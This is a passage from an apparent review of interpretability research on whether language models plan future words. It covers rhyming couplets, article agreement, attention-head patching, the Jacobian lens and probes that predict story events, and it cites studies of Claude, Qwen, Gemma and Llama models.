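The path-finding model can't reliably choose the right branch without working out what lies beyond it, and Leela learned from the results of an earlier program's search through possible moves. Training therefore strongly rewarded looking ahead in both models. Prose usually allows many acceptable continuations, and a model can often predict the next word well from the preceding text without looking further ahead. Human writers plan, so their text may reward some look-ahead, but the small myopia gap in GPT-2 suggests the reward is modest for a small model reading short passages.

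The puzzles also make look-ahead easier to carry out. The path-finding model receives its goal in the prompt, whereas a model writing a story may have to choose an ending before it can work towards one. The chess network has a hidden state for the square h4 before any rook moves there, which gives it a natural place to store information about that move. A language model has no hidden state for a word it hasn't written yet, so it would have to store information about that word at an earlier token. Jenner and colleagues say that their results don't support immediate conclusions about language models, and Brinkmann and colleagues leave open whether large language models use similar mechanisms even for path-finding.

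Look-ahead may still be important in particular passages despite the small average gap. A gap of 0.12 could come from a slight loss at every token or from a loss of 2.4 at one token in twenty. Rofin and colleagues found that, in a pretrained language model, the features with extremely high or low influence on later tokens tended to relate to formal reasoning, such as code. The amount of pre-caching may therefore depend heavily on what the model is reading or writing.

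## Tracing circuits: words chosen before they are written

Rhyming couplets are a good place to look for planning in ordinary language, because a model could choose the second line's last word as soon as the first line ends. Researchers have traced how models write couplets and other short texts, and have found internal representations of words the models had not yet written. They have also changed these representations to see what the models write instead.

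The clearest evidence of planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. When researchers changed a representation at the line break in a rhyming poem, the model changed both the rhyme word and the words leading up to it. In Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, planned words rarely affected more than the few words before them. However, researchers using a different test found signs in many open models that planned words affect longer stretches of the text before them.

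### From hidden states to a graph

The feed-forward network in each layer is hard to interpret, because a single one of its neurons often responds to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a separate network that researchers train to imitate it. The transcoder takes the same input h and predicts the same output, but it does so through a long list of numbers z, called features, most of which are zero on any given text:

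z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

predicted output = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrices W and vectors b are learned, and f is a simple function that can set negative values to zero. Training penalises both wrong predictions and activity in z, and the second penalty encourages each feature to respond to a single concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose probability it raises. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer for the Qwen-3 models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million features in total for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their version of the transcoder lets a feature contribute to the feed-forward output of every later layer.

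An attribution graph shows how these features led to one output on one prompt. Researchers build it in four steps:

1. They replace each feed-forward network with its transcoder and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the model's output stays the same.
2. They fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. They also fix the factors that rescale the vectors between layers. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the input tokens and the transcoders' errors.
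3. They start from the output token, calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to it, and repeat this for the features that contributed most.
4. They remove weak links and group features with similar meanings.

The strength of a link from a source feature s to a target feature t is

link = zₛ × (eₜ · M dₛ)

Here zₛ is the source's activation, dₛ is the vector it writes, and eₜ is the vector that the target responds to. M represents the route between them, which can run along the residual stream at one token or through attention heads to a later token. Suppose an "accountant" feature has an activation of 4, and each unit of it adds 0.5 to the input of a feature that promotes "an", so the link has a strength of 2. Setting the first feature to zero removes that 2 from the second feature's input, and multiplying the first by five raises the contribution to 10.

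Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't show why the heads attended where they did. It also describes the substitute model, so it only suggests how the original works. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a chain from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this chain by suppressing the "Texas" features in the original model and activating "California" features in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento". They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes.

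### "Rabbit" at the line break

In the couplet experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An important part of the circuit for "rabbit" was at the newline token, before the second line had begun. Features at "it" activated features for rhyming sounds, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to features that promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, reaching the end of the line before looking for a word that both rhymed and made sense.

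The researchers tested this by changing the candidate features at the newline. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote lines ending in "habit" instead, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both candidates and activated a "green" feature from another poem, the model ended the line with "green", even though this doesn't rhyme with "grab it". They repeated this second intervention at every other token, but it worked only at the newline. If the "green" feature just made the word more likely wherever it was active, the intervention should have worked at other tokens too.

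The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line to suit "habit". These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning. "Rabbit" is the seventh word of its line, so the representation forms well before the model writes the word.

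To see how often such changes work, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green" or the path of "a lone white rabbit". But the 70% counts only final words, and they don't report how often the rest of the line led up to the injected word. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing before "green" prepares for it.

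*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems studied. The model may not plan in the other half, or it may plan words for which the transcoder has no features. Other researchers can't settle this by repeating the experiment, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

### Choosing "an" for "accountant"

Open models allow a more systematic test. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models sentences in which a short function word has to agree with a later content word. The first task uses sentences like the accountant example, where the model chooses between "a" and "an". In the second task, some animals leave a group and the model has to continue "Now there" with "is" or "are", depending on how many remain. The third uses Spanish descriptions of objects and animals, where the choice between "el" and "la" depends on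 the noun's gender.

They measured recall, which is how often the model predicted a given form when that form was needed. This matters because 353 of the 458 nouns in the first task take "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time without planning.

| Task | Recall of the easier form | Recall of the harder form |
|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | "a": above 0.8 in every model | "an": zero at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, rising at 4 and 8 billion, above 0.8 at 14 billion |
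| "is" or "are" | "are": high in every model | "is": poor up to 4 billion parameters, perfect from 8 billion |
| "el" or "la" | "el": high but not perfect | "la": rises with size but never exceeds 0.6 |

Small models failed at the second task. They produced sentences such as "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for planning features at the last token of the prompt. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it raised the probability of the planned word, or if that word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph for the accountant sentence, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an".

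To test whether the models use these features, the researchers set them to zero in cases a model got right, and multiplied them by five in cases it got wrong. Zeroing them lowered the probability of the correct article, and boosting them raised it sharply, but almost only where the answer was "an". One would expect this if "a" is the default and the planned word matters mainly when the model has to depart from it. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

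The fivefold boost also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often write the wrong article. These models seem to have the necessary links but don't activate the planning features reliably. Far fewer of these features were active when the models failed than when they succeeded. In Spanish, neither intervention had much effect. Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features, and those they found responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender.

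In the English results, most of the planning features' effect on the article depends on later features, probably including those that promote a particular article. Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the vector an "accountant" feature writes resembles the output vector for "an", so the feature raises the probability of "an" directly, without a further step that works out which article fits. They changed the planning features again but froze all the others, so that only direct effects remained. Zeroing the planning features now did less harm, and boosting them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it.

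Hanna and Ameisen also tried ten Chinese sentences. Chinese places a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English speakers say "four head of cattle", and which one depends on the noun. When the researchers replaced one sentence's planning features with another's, the measure word changed accordingly in 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52.2% in the largest. Direct effects alone produced about half those rates, so they explain more here than in English. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that a feature for the noun can promote them directly.

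### Is "an accountant" a single phrase?

A sceptic could say that "an accountant" is a stored phrase. Models often write a long word as several tokens, and nobody would call it planning when the first token of "accountant" leads to the second. If "an accountant" works the same way, the model retrieves the whole phrase and "an" is just its first token.

Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where it is much less plausible that "is 1" is a single stored unit. The small models' mistakes support this reply, because a model that stored the verb and number as a unit would not write "there are 1 dog" after working out the number 1.

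Another of their experiments counts against at least the simplest form of the objection. They supplied the wrong article and let the models continue. The best models still wrote the expected noun in 30–40% of cases, producing combinations such as "a accountant", which are rare in ordinary text. The noun must therefore have some representation separate from the phrase with the correct article.

None of this shows that a model can plan a clause or a sentence. In each task, the planned word comes right after the word it influences, and the model may have learned the agreement rule from a huge number of examples. When Hanna and Ameisen activated the same planning features in the middle of children's stories, the models often wrote the planned word but rarely put "a" or "an" before it. So the features lead to the right article when the sentence already calls for one, but they don't usually make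 the model build a phrase that needs one.

### Rhymes without a lead-up in Qwen-3

Couplets give a model more room to prepare. Hanna and Ameisen asked Qwen-3 models to complete 985 couplets whose first lines the 32-billion-parameter model had written. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if words that share only a vowel count as rhymes.

The larger models' graphs show little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of the line, features that represent this position become active, and attention heads bring over the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. Boosting these position features a few tokens into the line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens early. The model can therefore rhyme by retrieving the sound late, without choosing a word at the line break.

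The rhyme features at the end of the first line still control the ending. When the researchers suppressed them there and activated the rhyme features from another couplet, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, not far below their normal rate. This is forward planning, although the models represent a sound rather than a particular word.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original line and from the line the model wrote under the intervention, then had the model finish both while they kept activating the new rhyme. If the second line led up to the new rhyme, the model should have found it easier to finish that line with it. The model did about equally well on both.

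The lines themselves had changed, and in the two larger models they diverged from the original sooner than lines written with random sampling did. An intervention can therefore alter the words before a rhyme without making them suit it better. This is a reason to be careful with the examples from Claude. "Like a starving" clearly suits "rabbit", but a different line is evidence of backward planning only if its words help reach the new ending.

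Some of the larger models' graphs did contain features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen activated such features while the models continued short fragments of children's stories. In one story, a girl originally saw a cat and started to follow it, but with the feature activated she "saw a cat in the night". In other cases, the models wrote a suitable phrase leading up to the word "dream", such as "had a recurring dream".

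The researchers counted a success only if the continuation contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the wording leading up to it. Larger models did better, but even the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in only about 10% of cases. They describe this as possible local planning for short phrases. Success also depended on the strength of the intervention, since too strong a boost could make a model write the word where it made no sense.

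### Rhyme and steering in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method that needs no transcoder. They steered 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, by taking the average difference between a model's states for two rhyme families and adding it to the state at a single token. They had 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, and used 85 to calculate the difference and 20 to test its effect. Each model wrote 50 second lines for every test line.

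After steering, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were among the weakest at rhyming.

Maar and colleagues used a regeneration test to measure the lead-up. They took a line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed its last word and the whole first line so that the model had nothing to rhyme with, and had the model finish it. If the model still produces "trick" or another word from the same rhyme family more often than chance, the remaining words must favour the rhyme. They defined chance as the average rate at which the other nine families appeared.

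All 23 models scored above chance. Steered lines led back to the new rhyme family about as often as ordinary lines led back to theirs. In one example, Gemma2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Scores were higher in larger models and in models that had undergone instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow requests.

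However, the test may partly measure subject matter. The average state for lines ending in "-ight" probably reflects both their sound and their usual subjects, such as light and night. Steering with it could make the model write about a golden glow, after which "light" is an obvious last word whether or not the model planned it. Subject matter can also affect the result without steering, since a first line about a bird's wing makes a second line about singing more likely. A change of subject is a less likely explanation when both endings suit the same first line, as "rabbit" and "habit" did in the comparison by Lindsey and colleagues.

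Maar and colleagues also steered the models' answers to questions, using pairs of nouns that need different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale". Adding the direction at the end of the question shifted the balance between "a" and "an" toward the article that fit the new noun in all 23 models. In a small additional experiment, Gemma3 27B showed signs of planning several tokens ahead by using a verb that agreed with the planned answer.

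Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models, usually when applied in the lower layers. Steering at the newline, where Lindsey and colleagues found Claude's planned words, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. When the researchers stopped later tokens in Gemma3 27B from attending to just one of these two positions, the model could still rhyme and prepare for the rhyme fairly well. It did badly at both when they blocked both positions, so each can partly substitute for the other.

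### Differences between models and over distance

The studies agree that an early state can determine a later word, even one at the end of the next line, but they agree much less about how far back that word influences the text.

| Study and model | Distance from the changed state to the planned word | Effect on that word | Effect on the words before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | One line of verse; seven words in the "rabbit" example | Injected word ended 70% of lines | Clear in the examples, no overall rate |
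| Hanna and Ameisen, Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters | Usually two tokens, as in "an accountant" | Boosted features seldom put "a" or "an" before the noun in stories, but often produced it | Correct "an" in over 80% of cases |
| Hanna and Ameisen, Qwen-3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters | One line of verse | New rhyme in about 40% of couplets | Changed, but no better suited to the new rhyme |
| Maar and colleagues, 23 open models | One line of verse | New rhyme about as often as the normal one in most models | Favoured the new rhyme about as much as ordinary lines favour theirs |

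Both open-model studies used Qwen-3 models, so the choice of models can't be the only reason they disagree about lead-ups. Their tests differ in two ways that could explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept supplying the new rhyme while the model finished the line. The model may therefore not have needed the lead-up, and the test could have missed a weak effect. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes their test more sensitive to the remaining words, but also to the subject matter of those words.

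The interventions differ too. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the rhyme features their rules identified, and they acknowledge that these rules miss many. Maar and colleagues changed the state along its whole average difference, which includes information that no transcoder feature captures. Both sets of results would be compatible with a weak or partial lead-up in Qwen-3, but Hanna and Ameisen's would be hard to reconcile with a reliable plan for the whole line.

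Size probably matters as well. Among the Qwen-3 models, the ability to control a later word appeared at smaller sizes than the ability to prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn, because the model must learn how to prepare for each word in each kind of context, and that training may do little to encourage it. In ordinary training, each next token comes from the original text. A model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so the mistake doesn't affect the later prediction. They expect more pressure to plan when a model learns from text it has written itself, as in some reinforcement learning, but they did not test this.

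### Reading a planned word with the Jacobian lens

Steering towards a rhyme family can't show whether a state contains one particular word. With the Jacobian lens, a method from July 2026, researchers can examine individual words without training a transcoder. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes the method and uses it mainly to study Claude Sonnet 4.5.

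An older method, the logit lens, multiplies an intermediate state by the model's output matrix as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works well near the top of the model but poorly lower down, where later layers still have to transform the state. The Jacobian lens estimates what those layers usually do. Researchers calculate how a tiny change to the state at token t would change the final state at that token and at every later one, then average the result over many positions and 1,000 texts:

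J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, with t′ at or after t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the state at layer ℓ, W_U is the output matrix, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result ranks the tokens that such a state tends to make the model write. Because the average includes later positions, a word can rank highly long before the model writes it.

A high rank doesn't mean that the model will write the word. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through "crookedly", "orange" ranked first at several layers, although it wasn't in the sentence. The lens uses no labels, so it can't memorise them as a probe can. But it reflects a state's average effect across many texts, so finding out what the state does in a particular text still requires an intervention.

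The lens also provides a way to intervene. Each token has its own direction in the hidden state, and researchers can exchange the amounts of two tokens while leaving everything else unchanged:

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

The matrix V contains the two directions, and c contains the amount of each in the state. For example, if c is 3 for "soccer" and 0.5 for "rugby", the swap makes it 0.5 for "soccer" and 3 for "rugby". In the experiment, the model had silently chosen a sport and was about to name it. After the researchers swapped the two amounts at every token, it answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

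In a couplet, the same operation could exchange "fight" for "light" at the end of the first line, changing the word but keeping the rhyme sound. If the second line then ended in "light", the state must have held more than the rhyme sound that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3. Showing backward planning would also require the rest of the line to suit "light" better than "fight". A failed swap would be harder to interpret, because the lens gives noisy readings in roughly the first third of the layers and, in its basic form, has no direction for words of more than one token.

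## Patching heads: how a planned word reaches the output

To end a couplet on a rhyme, a model has to get information from the end of the first line to the end of the second. Only attention heads move information between tokens, so researchers can look for the heads that carry the rhyme by patching their outputs. The clearest result comes from Gemma-3-27B, where five heads near the middle of the model copy the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the line break. Most other open models seem to read the rhyme directly from that word. A study of a much smaller model found its main effect at a different token, so its results only appear to contradict this.

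### Rhyme information at the line break

Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, then removed the second lines and let open models write their own. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night." Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the model's line, and tested them on the rest. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, probes predicted it far better from the states at "fright" and at the newline than from states inside the second line.

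As a control, they trained similar probes on ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, which is about the average distance from the newline to the rhyme word, the probes did no better than guesses based on how common each token was. So hidden states don't reveal every token at that distance. But the control doesn't show that a model has chosen "night" at the newline, because a probe could guess "night" from information about "fright" that remains in the hidden state.

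The advantage of the newline over the first token of the second line grew with model size. In Gemma-3 it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 it was indistinguishable from zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters, but clear in the largest models.

### Which models use it

To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui took five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". Each prompt also included the first few words of the second line. While a model completed the "fright" version, they replaced its state at one token with the state from the "fear" version and checked whether the second line then rhymed with "fear". One successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear". They sampled 20 completions per pair, so each rate comes from 100 completions but only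 five pairs.

The table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme when they patched every layer at one token:

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the other 13 of the 14 models tested, the newline rate never exceeded 7%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can read rhyme information at the newline, but changing the state there has almost no effect on the rhyme. Later tokens can still attend directly to "fright".

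Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time shows at which layers the change happens. In the early layers, the state at "fright" controls the rhyme. Around layer 30, its influence drops sharply and the newline's rises, peaking at 63% at layer 33 (95% confidence interval: 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff. The rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

The newline is therefore normally the main source, although Maar and colleagues' blocking test showed that the last word can partly substitute for it.

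### Five heads in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui then looked for the heads that bring the rhyme to the newline. Patching any single head in layers 27 to 45 had no measurable effect. They ranked the heads by attention from the newline to the last word and patched several at once. Three heads put at least 95% of their attention on that word, but patching those three together did almost nothing. Patching the top five made the model switch rhymes in 46% of completions.

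This simple patch takes the heads' outputs from a run on the "fear" prompt, so those outputs could include information that reached the newline by other routes. To isolate the route from the last word, Ma and Rui used path patching in two stages. They first replaced only the state at "fright" with the state at "fear" and recorded each chosen head's output at the newline. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal "fright" run.

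When Ma and Rui patched the same five heads, the model switched in 57% of completions. That is 90% of the rate they got by replacing the newline's whole state at the best layer, which was 63%. The rate was zero when they patched random heads or heads chosen for their attention to the comma. It was also zero when they patched feed-forward layers at the newline, so the transfer depends on attention.

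The fraction is uncertain because there were only five pairs, and its confidence interval extends above 100%. It is also unclear whether five is the right number of heads, since rates stayed between 44% and 57% for sets of five to nine heads, then fell to 32% with 15.

Each head may contribute to the new rhyme even though patching a single head showed no effect, because the rhyme changes only when the new one's logit exceeds the old one's. In an invented example, suppose the old rhyme's logit starts 6 higher and each patched head closes the gap by 1.25. If these are the only two options, the new rhyme has a probability of about 1% after one head, 10% after three and 56% after five. Several modest contributions could therefore produce the jump that Ma and Rui found.

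The five heads are in layers 28 and 30 of 62, a relative depth of 0.45 to 0.48, so their location is not evidence that the last layers gather distant context. They also read a word only two tokens back, since Gemma treats the comma and the newline as separate tokens. They carry a constraint on how the next line should end, and the experiment doesn't require them to condense a passage, or even the first line.

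### From the line break to the next line

A second set of heads has to carry the rhyme from the end of the first line to the words of the second. Maar and colleagues found two such heads in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma2 9B, about 70% of the way through the model's layers. They steered the model towards a new rhyme at the newline, recorded the two heads' outputs at a later token, and inserted only those outputs into a run without steering.

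In one couplet, the first line ends in "brick" and the second begins "And stood for years, enduring". The model normally continues with "every trick", but when steered towards "-ain" it prefers "sun and rain". The researchers measured the difference between the logits of the first tokens of the two endings. It was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with only the two heads patched. The heads therefore accounted for

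(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) ≈ 89% of the effect.

Across the four couplets tested, the figure ranged from 59% to 93%. In this example, the heads affect the choice between "every" and "sun", before the model reaches the rhyme. This is more direct evidence of backward planning than a change in the rhyme alone would be, but it comes from steered runs and from places where steering had a large effect.

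Both heads attend to the first line's last word and to the newline throughout the second line, but they strongly affect the next token only at some positions, usually near the end of that line. Feed-forward layers then turn the rhyme information into predictions of particular words. Ma and Rui patched feed-forward layers at the newline, where the rhyme information arrives, while the layers described here act later in the text, so the two results don't conflict. The two heads contributed little when the model answered questions, so they don't seem to carry planned words in general.

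### Push and pull in a smaller model

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reported signs of planning in Gemma 2 2B, a model that has 26 layers with eight attention heads each. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean a pattern in which a model commits to an answer early, attention heads carry the commitment forward, and no later layer corrects it.

The experiments use a suppress-and-inject method similar to the one used on the "rabbit" couplet. In one poem, the third line is "She wandered in the dark about" and the last begins "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin pushed transcoder features for "-out" rhymes in the negative direction and added a feature for "around", intervening at one token at a time. Intervening at the last token of the prompt raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.457. Intervening at any other token had almost no effect.

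To find out which heads responded, Jacopin compared how strongly each attended to the supposed planning site with and without the intervention. The largest change was in head 5 of layer 21, whose attention weight on that token fell from 0.316 to 0.270. In head 6 of layer 20, it rose from 0.107 to 0.134. Jacopin describes this as a push-pull effect, in which some heads shift away from the natural rhyme while others shift toward the new one. When Jacopin injected the new feature without suppressing the old ones, the change in head 5 was about a thirteenth as large.

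This is weaker evidence than patching the heads' outputs, because it doesn't show that the heads carried the rhyme. The Gemma measurements also come from a single prompt for each transcoder. In Llama 3.2 1B, the head with the largest change differed between rhymes, so head 5's role in Gemma may not extend to other models or even to many other poems.

### Does the line break matter in small models?

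In a July 2026 revision, Jacopin explains that the planning site in Gemma 2 2B is the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyme word. An intervention there can change the next word even if no plan formed earlier in the line. An earlier planning site would be surprising in a model with about 2 billion parameters, because Ma and Rui found no effect at the newline in any Gemma-3 model below 27 billion.

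Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, then tested the newline in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, the prompt ended at the newline after the third line, so the model had to write the whole fourth line. Injecting "around" at that newline in Gemma 2 2B, while suppressing the "-out" features, made 703 of 720 lines begin with "around" but did not change the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still rhymes with the original poem.

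Counting every line that ends in the injected rhyme makes the injection look more successful than it was, because many of those lines merely repeated the injected word. That count rose from 21 to 38. When Jacopin excluded lines that contained the injected word anywhere before the last word, the count instead fell from 20 to 4.

Jacopin also ran a patching test that needs no transcoder. It takes pairs of poems identical up to the last word of the third line and replaces the newline's state in one with the state from the other, at every layer. Gemma 2 2B switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance. The two newline states differed, so they contained some trace of the different words, but this had no detectable effect on the rhyme. The test could have detected a switch in about 1.4% of lines.

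This agrees with Ma and Rui and removes the apparent conflict over the 2-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't establish a minimum model size. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme from the newline in Gemma2 9B, whereas patching the newline had no effect in Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. If size were the only factor, the 70-billion-parameter model should show the effect too. Gemma's separate newline token can't explain the difference either, since Gemma-3-12B also has one. Training or architecture may matter, but these experiments don't show which.

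### Injected plans and natural ones

Jacopin's later measurements show one way that injected and natural plans can differ. At the token where the intervention worked, neither the suppressed "-out" features nor the injected feature was normally active. Pushing an inactive feature below zero adds another artificial direction rather than removing a plan. The push-pull shift therefore shows how heads respond to two added directions, and it may be weak evidence of how they handle a rhyme that the model selects without intervention.

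The position of the effect is also less informative than its size, because almost any added direction would have its greatest effect there. When Jacopin injected random features into Gemma 2 2B, they too had their greatest effect on their own words at the last token of the prompt. The size of the effect was specific to the rhyme feature, since random features gave their words a probability of at most 0.0000036, compared with 0.48 for the real feature.

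In the Prolepsis experiments, Jacopin replaced the state at that token with a natural one, taken from a prompt that would lead to another rhyme. This greatly weakened the original prediction but never made the intended word the model's first choice. The result differs from that of injection, but the comparison is rough because the injection experiments measured the word's probability, not whether it ranked first.

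In Gemma-3-27B, both patching and steering at the newline can change the rhyme. Ma and Rui's patches to a single layer switched it in up to 63% of completions, while steering reached 85–95% in layers 30 to 40. The steering tests used different prompts and more rhymes, so the added steering direction may not account for the whole difference.

### Choosing what to describe next in an image

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, provide a different test, because researchers can see which part of an image a head attends to. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels and asked about each panel in turn. They scored each of the model's 1,152 heads by its average attention to the panel in question:

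gaze score = (A₁₁ + A₂₂ + … + A₆₆) / 6

Here Aₖₖ is the total attention to panel k when the question is about panel k. The 100 highest-scoring heads were mostly in layers 20 to 28 of 36. When the model described a whole strip, these heads' attention moved from panel to panel along with the text. Forcing them to attend to a chosen panel made the model's answer match that panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% by chance. Redirecting randomly chosen heads didn't work, and redirecting every head turned the output into nonsense.

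The model must choose what to describe before these heads can carry out that choice. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies how the same model makes the choice, using simpler strips in which each panel contains a shape and a letter. A typical question is "What is the letter inside the star?"

They copied activations from a run on one image and question into a run on another. Suppose the answer is in panel 5 in the first run and panel 2 in the second. If a patch carried the letter itself, the second run would give the first image's letter. If it carried a pointer to the panel, the second run would give the letter in its own panel 5. Three groups of heads passed this test for a pointer:

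| Heads | What they do | Layers | Answer follows the patched pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 binding heads | Match the shape named in the question to a panel | 15–21 | 85.9% |
| 16 relay heads | Carry the pointer to the colon before the answer | Mostly 19–23 | 87.5% |
| 32 gaze heads | Use the pointer to read the panel | 19–34 | 74.0% |

As a control for the binding and gaze heads, patching the same number of random heads moved the answer in at most 0.1% of cases. The relay heads were also necessary, since the model kept its answer in only 7.8% of cases when blocking stopped them from attending to the text, compared with 99.8% when random heads were blocked.

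If several panels contain the shape, the model has to track its place in the list. Gandikota and colleagues found that the comma after each letter stores this information. In one test, they copied the comma's state from a run that had listed the letters from panels 2 and 4 into a run that had not answered yet, where the matching shapes were in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. The model would go to panel 3 next if the comma stored a count of finished answers, and to panel 1 if it stored which panels were finished. When they copied the state at layer 20, the model went to panel 6 in 98.4% of cases, so the comma had stored the position of the last panel listed, panel 4.

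A probe on the comma's state at layer 20 could also identify the next panel with 100% accuracy, before the model had written the letter. This resembles a writer keeping their place on a list more than someone working out an ending, because the whole image is available from the start, the model looks one item ahead, and the test has no words in between that the model could adapt to suit the answer.

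The study also bears on how to choose heads to patch. Gandikota and colleagues ranked heads by how much patching each one changed the logit of the expected answer. Their 32 gaze heads moved the answer more often than the 100 that Gandikota and Bau had chosen by attention (74.0% against 64.2%), although the letter task is narrower than describing comics. Ma and Rui also chose their heads by attention, and judged each by whether the finished line changed its rhyme. Measuring logits might reveal contributions from single heads in Gemma-3-27B that were too small to change the rhyme, and might select a somewhat different five heads.

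## Studies of whole stories

The rhyme experiments test look-ahead over one line of verse, where a researcher can check a single word. Stories are harder to study because a writer usually sets up events, and the same event can be worded in many ways. Four studies of longer narratives from 2026 found that hidden states contain some information about the next event in a story, and that models rely on certain internal features when they process narrative, but none of the studies traced a plot to an attention head.

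### Predicting the kind of event that comes next

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, gave four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. The models had no outline to follow. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then marked the main events in each story, meaning developments that leave the characters or their world in a new state. It marked 23,355 events, about 12 per story, and gave each at least one of three labels:

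- internal, for a change in a character's thoughts, feelings or motives (54.5% of events)
- social, for a change in relationships or social structure (25.8%)
- world-state, for a change in the surroundings, such as a storm or a stolen ring (58.1%)

The labels make stories with different plots comparable, because a quarrel between sisters and a treaty between planets both count as social events. However, a probe for these labels can predict only that a social event is coming, not who will quarrel or why.

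Three people checked the annotations in 30 of the stories. At least two of the three accepted 91.9% of the marked events, compared with 28.6% of control passages that described minor actions and 4.9% of those that were clearly background. The labels are therefore reasonable, though all the human checks used stories from one model, OLMo.

Jung and colleagues took the model's hidden state at the last token of each event and trained linear probes on it to predict the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on. They measured success by average precision. To calculate it for a label, they ranked the test cases from most to least likely to have the label, according to the probe. At each case that did have the label, they took the share of cases up to that point that had it, then averaged those shares. If only two cases have the label and they rank first and third, the average precision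 is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. A probe that gave every case the same score would have an average precision equal to the label's base rate.

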